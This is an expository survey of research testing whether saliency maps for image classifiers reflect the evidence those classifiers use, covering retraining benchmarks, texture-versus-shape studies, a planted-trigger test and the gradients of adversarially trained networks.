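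Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a map can also get a good score without describing the classifier. In a simplified version of their example, an image has two independent random pixels, and the correct label equals the first. If a badly trained classifier uses the second pixel, an accurate map marks that one. Removing it doesn't lower the accuracy of a new network, which can read the label from the first pixel. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the classifier does, gets the best possible score, because a new network trained without that pixel can only guess.

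The same effect appeared in photographs. On bird images, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks 71% accurate, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left them only 28% accurate. Neither procedure uses a classifier to choose which pixels to remove, so ROAR favours maps that highlight connected regions.

Blurring a saliency map makes its highest-ranked pixels more connected. It can't add information about the classifier, because it uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR meant to reduce other biases. The two averaging methods may therefore succeed partly because they tend to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score, rather than rejecting ROAR.

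### Comparing the highest and lowest ranks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the comparison. Their measure, DiffROAR, ranks pixel values by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign. They keep only the top k% in each image, set the rest to zero, and retrain. They repeat this with the bottom k% and compute

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

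If retrained networks are 60% accurate with the top fifth of the values and 65% accurate with the bottom fifth, DiffROAR is −5 percentage points. A random ranking gives zero on average. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting, with these results for ordinary networks:

| Images | Network | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Multilayer perceptron | Positive |
| Fashion-MNIST | Multilayer perceptron | Near zero at most levels |
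| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when k is below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative when k is below 40% |

For the two ResNets, the values with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive scores on all four datasets, and training them to resist larger changes raised the scores further.

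This comparison is fairer than ROAR because it keeps equal numbers of values, but the top and bottom groups may still differ in how connected they are. The retrained networks can also use information that the original network ignored. Shah and colleagues call the lack of known answers a key shortcoming of such tests and designed artificial images to address it.

### Gradients on an uninformative block

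Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same pattern of lines. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and erasing the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so they clearly didn't rely on it. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks, both a ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron, highlighted the null block as well as the digit. Adversarially trained networks had large gradients only on the digit.

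Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was marking places where a digit could have been. To test this, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top. The null block, now always at the bottom, was no longer highlighted in the maps. They call the original effect feature leakage, because features that matter in other images leak into the map of the image being explained.

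A smaller example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose an image has ten values, all zero except one of the first five, which is 1 or −1 depending on the class. The sign of the sum of the first five values classifies every image correctly. The gradient of this sum is 1 at all five positions, wherever the signal is, and 0 at the other five. A very wide multilayer perceptron trained on such images also had equal gradients at the five positions. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have equal gradients there while separating the classes by the largest possible margin.

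The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, because a signal in any of the five positions would change the score. But it is a poor guide to which pixels the classifier relies on, because four of those positions are empty in any given image. Objects also vary in position in real photographs, so some of the bright pixels around a zebra in a saliency map may mark places where its head could have been.

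### Finding a planted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested saliency methods on a network with a planted fault. They pasted small pictures into about one in 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. The trained ResNet-50 classified almost any photograph with a smiley emoji as a bullfrog, and almost any with a clownfish as an albatross. Four such triggers produced the label assigned in training 92–98% of the time. Because adding a trigger changes the network's output, this is stronger evidence that the network relies on it than benchmarks based only on the images can give.

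Casper and colleagues used 16 methods to compute maps for 100 photographs containing triggers, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same faults. Ten of the methods used gradients, and the other six altered the input and measured the effect. They scored each map by its correlation with a mask that was 1 at every trigger pixel and 0 elsewhere, and used an edge detector as the baseline.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The raw gradient and four of the other input-altering methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and guided backpropagation did not. The raw gradient may have had an advantage if the software took its absolute values, since negative values on the trigger lower the correlation with a mask of zeros and ones.

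A map can be right and still have a low correlation with the whole trigger. The triggers were 64 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide, and a network might recognise the emoji from its eyes and mouth alone. If the network used a quarter of the trigger's pixels, a map that marked only those pixels would have a correlation of just 0.48. Casper and colleagues knew that the network responded to the clownfish picture, but not whether it used the fish's outline, colours or stripes.

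## Do the maps show the texture and fine detail that recognition needs?

Leaving texture out of a saliency map is a serious problem only if classifiers rely on texture. Several groups have measured this reliance without saliency maps and reached different conclusions.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In 2019, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by their surfaces, whereas people go by shape. Their evidence came from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They made these images with style transfer, a technique that repaints a picture with the surface patterns of a different one. If a network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", it has followed the texture. A network's shape bias is

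shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Answers that match neither class don't count. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, report this measure for older and newer networks. It was 0.12 for VGG19 and 0.18 for ResNet101, so about 82% of ResNet101's counted answers matched the texture. A vision transformer reached 0.46, and one version of CLIP, a network that learns by matching photographs with captions, reached 0.56.

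Researchers still build on the 2019 claim. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, treats texture bias as a basic flaw of convolutional networks and reports a design that lowers it from 55% to 30% in a ResNet-50. But the measured bias can change with how recognisable and how balanced the shape and texture cues are, and with which labels count as answers, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), as cited by Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*.

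Burgert and colleagues criticise the images. The texture cue also carries colour and pieces of shape, so a boat with the texture of a chair still contains parts of chairs. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also object that a forced choice shows which cue determines the answer when two cues conflict, and that a network may still rely on the other cue in ordinary photographs.

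### Removing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore used suppression tests, which remove one property from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy falls. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 everyday classes. To remove global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only where their colours are similar, so it smooths fur but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written class names instead of icons.

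The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

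The ResNet50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed and almost three quarters when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected this instead of a bias towards texture. With longer training and more varied image alterations, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy on 6 by 6 shuffled images, so the architecture alone can't explain the weakness. Differences in training don't fully explain it either, because EfficientNet, another convolutional network with an elaborate training recipe, kept only 24%. CLIP came closest to people in every test except the one without colour, where EfficientNet kept slightly more of its accuracy.

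The exact figures depend on the scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right class a probability above 50%. When they required only that the right class be the most probable, the basic ResNet50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, and the order of the four properties stayed the same.

They also tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that for 88% of them, removing local shape hurt recognition more than removing texture did. The classes with unusually low reliance on local shape included zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls. All four have repeating patterns that survive shuffling, so an accurate map of a zebra should probably show the stripes.

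### Do the shuffled pieces still contain the texture?

The case for local shape depends on whether shuffling the pieces of a 6 by 6 grid leaves texture intact. Each piece was about 37 pixels wide, cut from a photograph 224 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the variation within small windows and by the share of high frequencies, and the shuffled images scored 100% on both. But both measures are capped at 100%, so they can't reflect the extra high frequencies at the new borders between pieces.

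A texture is also a pattern over many pixels, and the cuts interrupt it. If a network detects fur with a window of 17 by 17 pixels, the window fits inside a 37-pixel piece in 21 × 21 of its 37 × 37 positions, or 32% of them. In the larger pieces of the 3 by 3 grid, it fits in 62%. In the other positions the window crosses a border, so even a network that used only fur would lose accuracy, and more so with the finer grid.

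The borders are a problem in themselves. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the border lines from shuffled images onto intact photographs:

| Network | Grid | Accuracy kept with lines only | Accuracy kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 4 by 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 8 by 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 4 by 4 | 87.0% | 83.7% |
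| ResNet50, modern training | 8 by 8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

They are right that shuffling does more damage than the lines alone, but the lines still account for about half of the basic ResNet50's loss on the 8 by 8 grid and about two thirds of the modern one's. The lines also interrupt some real edges, so not all of that loss is an artefact.

Heinert and colleagues got the opposite ranking with different ways of removing shape and texture. To remove shape, they divided each image into 32 irregular cells and filled every cell with a randomly chosen part of the photograph. The cells averaged 1,568 pixels in area, slightly more than Burgert and colleagues' pieces. ResNet101's accuracy was 85% on these images, compared with 99% on the originals. It fell to 33% when strong smoothing removed the texture but kept the main edges.

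Some of the contrast with Burgert and colleagues may come from the networks' training, but how the images are cut clearly matters. Across all of Heinert and colleagues' networks, accuracy averaged 85% with irregular cells, 69% with an 8 by 8 grid of squares, and 34% with a similar grid turned by 45 degrees. All three procedures keep pieces of texture and destroy their arrangement, so the test can't be measuring reliance on shape alone if its results differ this much.

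The strength of each alteration matters too. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, whereas shuffling the 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang and colleagues make this objection and try to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each image by the strength of small wave patterns in 21 regions, then compare the spread between the 16 categories with the spread within them. If J is the ratio of the first spread to the second, the damage is

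SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

An alteration that lowers J from 2.0 to 1.5 has an SDI (Semantic Degradation Index) of 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred the images to remove texture and warped them smoothly to remove shape, which avoids borders. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, so the researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

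Matching the damage is an improvement, but this way of doing it has weaknesses. Blurring softens edges as well as texture, so part of the loss may come from local shape. The scale measures the loss in a set of hand-designed features, which may not reflect what a network could still use. Jiang and colleagues also fitted the scale to the same 800 photographs on which they measured J, using up to 512 components, which may exaggerate how well the original categories separate. They say their conclusion holds only for the alterations, networks and reference features they chose.

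Texture and local shape are probably too entangled at this scale to tell which one classifiers rely on. A tuft of fur is a texture, for example, but each hair in it is also a small contour. The studies agree better on a less specific claim, that older convolutional networks need intact detail a few dozen pixels across and many newer networks tolerate its loss better. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet50 relied much less on the arrangement of the whole object than on this detail. Colour mattered least in their tests and in those of Jiang and colleagues, although Singh and colleagues' flower classifiers show that this depends on the dataset.

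### Cells and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues applied the same tests to ResNet50 networks they had trained from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Removing texture reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells but little on images of retinas and skin.

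On the satellite images, removing texture greatly reduced accuracy on all five datasets, and removing colour also reduced it noticeably. Shuffling did less harm than on everyday photographs. Many satellite classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are repeating patterns. Starting from ImageNet weights made the satellite classifiers up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour, so two networks for the same task can depend on texture and colour to different degrees.

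These results are less affected by the problem of unequal damage, because they compare the effect of one alteration across different kinds of image. They also mean that a reader can't interpret a saliency map using a general rule such as "networks look at texture". A highlighted field in a satellite image and a highlighted face in a portrait may need different interpretations.

### Where without what

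Even when a classifier certainly uses texture, a map may fail to show it. Take a row of pixels with stripes one pixel wide, and two scores. One measures contrast by adding up the squared differences between neighbours, (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)². The other is four times the total brightness. If the stripes continue on both sides, the gradients are:

| Pixel value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the contrast score | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
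| Gradient of the brightness score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute value, both scores | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The signed gradients differ, but the usual display takes absolute values, which makes both maps look like an evenly bright patch. A reader would learn that the score is sensitive to this region but would learn nothing about the stripes. Showing the signs would help here, though strided filters can produce similar alternating signs even when the photograph has no stripes.

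Grad-CAM is too coarse to draw fur or narrow stripes at all.

A standard mathematical description of texture shows how much a heat map leaves out. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, use the Gram matrix, which researchers have long used to generate artificial textures. If F_im is the activation of filter i at position m, its entries are

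G_ij = Σₘ F_im F_jm.

An entry in the Gram matrix is large when two filters tend to respond strongly at the same positions. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so rearranging the activations in the same way for every filter doesn't change the matrix. For a layer with 64 filters, the matrix has 2,080 distinct entries. A heat map has only one number for each position, so it doesn't show which filters respond together.

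Naming the texture is also difficult. De Paolis and colleagues grouped 5,640 photographs of textures by their Gram matrices in 12 convolutional networks, then compared the groups with 47 classes based on human descriptions such as "striped" and "woven". The best network's groups shared about 2.7 bits of information with the human-based classes, compared with about 5.5 bits for perfect agreement. Someone who sees a bright flank on a saliency map and calls the feature "fur" is using a human category that may only partly match the network's grouping.

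Global shape raises a similar problem. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 square pieces in two ways, to form a wolf and an elephant, for example. They counted a pair as correct only if a network recognised both pictures, which would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of pairs. A vision transformer with ordinary training got 24% of pairs right and SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from captions, got 78%, although the two networks had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet.

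Both networks might give a high value to the piece that contains the wolf's eye, but the heat map wouldn't show that one of them also needs the eye to be in the right place relative to the legs. Doshi and colleagues studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and prevented each image patch from exchanging information with patches more than one or two steps away. Doing this in the middle layers sharply reduced the network's score on the pairs. The score therefore depended on relations between distant parts, which a heat map can't show because it only assigns values to individual pixels.

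Concept-based methods are meant to show what feature the network is responding to, as well as where it is. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues used on the woodpecker, shows example images for individual filters. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, takes many crops of photographs from one class and splits the network's activations into a few recurring patterns. It then estimates how much each pattern matters and maps where it occurs. With both methods, a person still has to decide what the examples have in common. If the crops all show striped flanks, the pattern might stand for stripes, for black and white, or for the curve of a belly. Blurring or recolouring the crops and checking whether the activation falls would distinguish between these possibilities.

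### Narrow maps and wide maps

Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, inferred directly from saliency maps how much networks attend to texture. They trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs together with copies filtered to smooth texture and keep edges. Compared with the Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary ResNet50, this network's maps covered a larger area and included the outlines of objects. They interpreted the wider maps as a sign that the network attended less to texture and more to overall shape, and the ordinary network's narrower maps as a sign of attention to texture.

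The width of a map depends on how far the evidence extends, and both texture and shape can extend over a large or a small area:

| What the network uses | Where the evidence lies | Expected map |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes all over the body | Whole animal | Wide |
| A distinctive patch of fur | One spot | Narrow |
| The outline of the whole body | Whole animal | Wide |
| The shape of an ear | One spot | Narrow |

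Grad-CAM multiplies each filter's activation by its weight, whether the filter detects a texture or a part of an object. If a filter for stripes has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 2 at 12 positions across a zebra, it adds 1 to the map at each of those positions. A filter for ears with the same weight and an activation of 6 at only one position adds 3 there. A network that uses the stripes therefore has a wider map than one that uses the ears.

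The examples in the main comparison also came from photographs that the new network classified correctly and the ordinary one got wrong. Narrow maps may therefore accompany wrong answers, whatever property caused the error.

Mishra and colleagues have better evidence than map width that their training reduced reliance on texture. Accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes, which have very little texture, rose from 13.0% to 24.5%. This supports their conclusion, but it doesn't show that the width of a network's maps indicates how much it relies on texture, since a network can get better at sketches whether its maps are wide or narrow.

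A network that relies less on texture can rely more on local contours without using the arrangement of the whole object. Doshi and colleagues found that training on images with altered textures greatly increased shape bias in cue-conflict tests but had little or no effect on recognition of the rearranged pieces.

One could test whether wider Grad-CAM maps indicate reliance on shape by measuring map width in many networks whose reliance on texture is already known from suppression tests. Heinert and colleagues' 43 classifiers would be suitable because they vary so much. With texture removed, VGG19 was 23% accurate and the largest vision transformer 92%. If width does indicate shape, maps should get steadily wider as this accuracy rises, when compared on images that all the networks classify correctly.

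### How few pixels are enough?

Another approach is to keep only the most important pixels and see whether the classifier still recognises the object. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the smallest sets of pixels that were enough. Their procedure starts with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal reduces the network's confidence least, stopping before confidence falls below a chosen level. It replaces masked pixels with the average colour. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they used gradients to choose many pixels to mask at a time.

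On CIFAR-10, networks remained at least 99% confident when shown less than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 of 1,024. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9% of the pixels to stay 90% confident. The pixels that were kept looked meaningless and often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, mostly in the sky.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10:

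| Test images | Trained on full images | Trained on the same kind of subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 95.2% | – |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the procedure | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Four people who looked at the chosen pixels recognised only 19.2% of the images, about twice the rate of guessing. A second ResNet18, trained the same way on full images, reached 25.8% accuracy on the first network's pixels. The pixels sufficient for one network are therefore mostly specific to that network, like its gradients.

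Carter and colleagues conclude from the last column that the tiny subsets contain real statistical signals of the classes, which networks can learn instead of the objects. There is a less worrying explanation for part of this result. The first network selected the pixels to preserve its own prediction, so the selection itself can encode that prediction, and a new network can learn from it. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, since new ResNet20 networks trained on the subsets were 92.49% accurate and the ResNet20 that had selected the pixels was 92.48% accurate on them. A random selection can't encode a prediction, so the 51.3% accuracy reached with random pixels is better evidence of how much class information survives in a few scattered pixels.

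The finding about confidence doesn't depend on retraining, and it affects how to read a grainy map. Fifty scattered pixels contain no continuous outline or patch of fur, yet the network is as confident as before. An accurate map of the pixels that are enough to produce this confidence would look like noise, and Carter and colleagues warn against methods that favour maps people find sensible. But a set of pixels that is enough on its own may not be the set the network uses when it is given the whole photograph, which may contain many such sets.

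Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, look for sufficient regions with a method called SEAMS. It adjusts a mask over the photograph, replaces the hidden parts with blurred and distorted versions of the same picture, and minimises

(change in the network's output)² + 2 × (share of the image that may stay visible).

To compare methods, they kept the 10% of pixels that each one ranked highest and filled in the rest by interpolation, with a little noise. The table shows the average probability that two vision transformers then gave to the class:

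| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Gradient × input | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| DAVE | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 76.3% |

SEAMS has an advantage because it searches for almost exactly what this test measures. Still, SmoothGrad's low score shows that the pixels with a strong influence on the network's output are not always enough to recognise the object. One reason may be that the test fills gaps by interpolation, which blurs the whole picture when the pixels are scattered but keeps some of the original detail when they form a connected region. If so, the difference between the methods partly reflects the networks' need for undamaged detail.

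The sufficient regions also differed between architectures. Masks for a small vision transformer and a ConvNeXt correlated at only 0.27 when both preserved the class probability, compared with 0.84 between repeated searches on the same network. Trędowicz and colleagues didn't retrain the networks for this comparison, so the 0.84 correlation doesn't measure stability across training seeds.

A region that is enough for recognition can contain several features the network might be using. For example, if the visible tenth of a zebra is a piece of its flank, it contains stripes, colours and short contours. Blurring only that piece, or turning it grey, would show which of these the network needs there.

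### Recognising the object from the map alone

The most direct test of whether a map contains the detail that recognition needs would be to ask people, or another classifier, to name the object from the map alone. Carter and colleagues' test with four people comes close, but their participants saw the original colours of the chosen pixels, whereas a saliency map contains only importance values.

Success in such a test would be easy to misread. Guided backpropagation would do very well, because it partly recovers the photograph even from a network with random weights. The test therefore needs maps from an untrained network and drawings from an edge detector for comparison. The possible results, with invented figures for the share of objects that people name correctly, are:

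| Trained network's map | Untrained network's map | Edge drawing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 75% | The detail comes from the photograph |
| 70% | 15% | 75% | Training determines which detail appears |
| 15% | 15% | 75% | The map contains too little detail for people |

The choice of class also matters, because a map computed for the class the network predicts can reveal that class, as Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets may do. In Gupta and Arora's maps of a handwritten 3, the signs of the values depended on the class. Computing all the maps for one fixed class would prevent this.

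To test for texture in particular, an experimenter could crop pictures of animals to the same silhouette, so that a zebra and a horse differ only in their surface. If the two can't be told apart in the maps, the classifier may still use stripes, because taking absolute values can turn stripes into an evenly bright patch. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with signed maps.

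## Why do adversarially trained networks give maps that look like the object?

Adversarially trained networks are the main case where a difference in saliency maps seems to match a difference in the features classifiers use. Their raw gradient maps often show a recognisable object with clear contours and little noise, and tests on altered photographs suggest that these networks depend less on texture.

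Adversarial training defends classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Networks trained this way are called robust.

### Training against the worst small change

For each batch of training images, the usual procedure is:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels.
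2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the error.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further from the original than a fixed budget ε, such as 4/255 of the pixel range.
4. Repeat these steps several times.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered image, keeping the original label.

The first step computes much the same quantity as a saliency map. If gᵢ is the derivative of the error for pixel value i, the straight-line approximation gives

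error after the worst change ≈ error + ε · Σ|gᵢ|,

because the most harmful change moves every value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. Adversarial training therefore acts approximately as a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, derivatives of only 0.01 for each of the 150,528 values would allow changes of 4/255 to shift a logit difference by about 24.

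Adversarial training penalizes a network when small changes to an image have a large effect on its score. These changes are too small to turn a zebra into a horse, so they shouldn't affect the score much. The penalty applies to small changes in every direction, but the network still has to separate the classes. It therefore keeps some sensitivity to changes that distinguish zebras from horses and loses most of its sensitivity to other changes.

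*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect with artificial data. Each example has one strong value, 1 or −1, that matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak values. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each with a mean of 0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak value is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all 10,000 predicts it very accurately.

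| | Classifier using the weak values | Classifier using the strong value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| Accuracy if every value can move by 0.08 | Under 0.1% | 95% |
| Gradient | Spread evenly over 10,000 values | On one value |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way relies mainly on input values that are weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gives those values no weight. Both gradients are accurate, so the robust classifier has a cleaner map because it uses different evidence. The robust classifier's accuracy is also about five percentage points lower.

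### Object structure in the plain gradient

Tsipras and colleagues compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. The maps show the gradient of the loss, which depends only on the predicted probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change those probabilities, so it can't have caused the difference.

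Another experiment altered images by following the gradient much further than in training. With robust networks, the images gained visible features of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of that class. With ordinary networks, the images only looked noisy. This is stronger evidence than the maps because the changes are large enough to see.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255 lowered this to 86.5%, and perturbations of up to 8/255 lowered it to 79.6%. But accuracy under attacks of those sizes rose from almost zero to 57.8% and 41.9%, respectively.

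Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared ordinary and robust versions of two ImageNet networks on 1,735 photographs that all four classified correctly. The plain gradients of the robust networks showed visible structure, such as the outline of a goblet. They also changed much less when random noise was added to the photographs. The average rank correlation between maps made before and after adding noise was about 36 times as high for robust networks as for ordinary ones, whose average must have been below 0.03 because a correlation can't exceed 1. However, robust training lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50.

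A clean map from an ordinary network doesn't show that the network behaves like a robust one. Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made the ordinary ResNet-50's maps up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's plain gradients. Guided backpropagation raised the average similarity, measured by SSIM, from 0.239 to 0.377. Both methods changed only the maps, so the ordinary network remained just as easy to fool.

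### Checking the maps against altered photographs

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used maps to form a hypothesis about the features, then tested it without maps. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. For each dataset, they compared nine robust networks with an ordinary one and an undertrained one. The undertrained network's accuracy was close to that of some robust networks, which helped control for the effects of lower accuracy.

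The SmoothGrad maps of the robust networks were sparse and followed the contours of objects, while those of the ordinary and undertrained networks were noisier. The difference remained when the researchers changed the textures in the photographs. They took this as a sign that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

If so, robust networks should cope better when texture disappears and worse when shape does. Zhang and Zhu altered the test images in three ways:

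- Stylising uses style transfer to replace a photograph's textures with those of a randomly chosen painting.
- Saturating pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1. At the highest level, 0.6 becomes almost 1 and 0.4 almost 0, leaving strong contours and little shading.
- Shuffling rearranges the pieces of a grid, as in the earlier tests of global and local shape.

The table gives the results for Caltech-256. The first row is each network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. The other rows show the percentage of the photographs it had classified correctly that it still recognised after the change.

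| | Ordinary | Undertrained | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| Stylised | 16.8 | 9.8 | 22.1 | 21.1 | 19.8 |
| Saturated | 20.0 | 23.1 | 34.8 | 45.5 | 51.9 |
| Shuffled, 2 by 2 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 58.1 |
| Shuffled, 4 by 4 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 26.5 | 20.1 |

The contours would be weak evidence on their own, but the tests confirm the reading of the maps. The robust networks were less accurate than the ordinary one on the original photographs, yet did better on stylised and saturated versions. They did worse on shuffled versions. On Tiny ImageNet, the gap was wider for stylised images, where the ordinary network scored 7.3% and the robust one with a budget of 4/255 scored 20.5%.

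The size of the shift is less certain. On stylised Caltech-256 photographs, the robust networks were only 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. The undertrained network also did badly on shuffled photographs, so lower accuracy or incomplete training may explain part of the robust networks' loss there. With a 4 by 4 grid, the robust network with the smallest budget did slightly better than the undertrained one, so only the robust networks with larger budgets clearly depend more on arrangement than the undertrained network does.

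Zhang and Zhu also separated coarse detail from fine detail with frequency filters. When only the low frequencies remained, a robust network recognised 71.1% of the photographs and an ordinary one 15.8%. When only the high frequencies remained, the robust network recognised 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%. This is the largest difference in the study, and it suggests that the robust network mainly stopped using very fine detail. But blurring softens contours and leaves broad stripes intact, so losing fine detail isn't quite the same as changing from texture to shape.

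That distinction may help explain a later disagreement, because a network can stop using fine grain without preferring shape to every kind of texture. In the older cue-conflict test, adversarial training appeared to increase shape preference even more than methods designed for that purpose. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that adversarial training had no significant effect on the preference between shape and texture in its revised benchmark.

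### Two explanations for the object in the map

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that robust networks use more human-like features because they are trained to ignore tiny pixel changes, which people also ignore. On this account, the object appears in the map because the network recognises it by features that people notice.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that assumes less similarity between networks and people. Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning an animal's head slightly, produce another natural photograph, but most, such as adding random speckle, do not. The paper calls the first kind on-manifold and the second off-manifold. If training removes the network's sensitivity to off-manifold changes, the remaining gradient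 consists of changes that look natural.

The two-pixel network from earlier can show why this sensitivity is easy to remove. Suppose that a and b are equal in every natural image, and that the score is 6a − 3b. The gradient splits into two perpendicular parts:

(6, −3) = (1.5, 1.5) + (4.5, −4.5).

The first part is on-manifold, because it changes both pixels equally. The second, off-manifold part accounts for 90% of the squared gradient but never affects the score of a natural image. A network with the score 1.5a + 1.5b gives every natural image the same score as the original network, but its squared gradient is 4.5 instead of 45. A penalty on the gradient therefore removes the off-manifold part without reducing accuracy, whereas shrinking the on-manifold part makes natural images harder to tell apart.

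Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the squared gradient equals the off-manifold share of the network's squared response to the noise. They then tested the idea with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At each image, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072. As they strengthened robust training, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell first, while sensitivity to on-manifold changes stayed about the same. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

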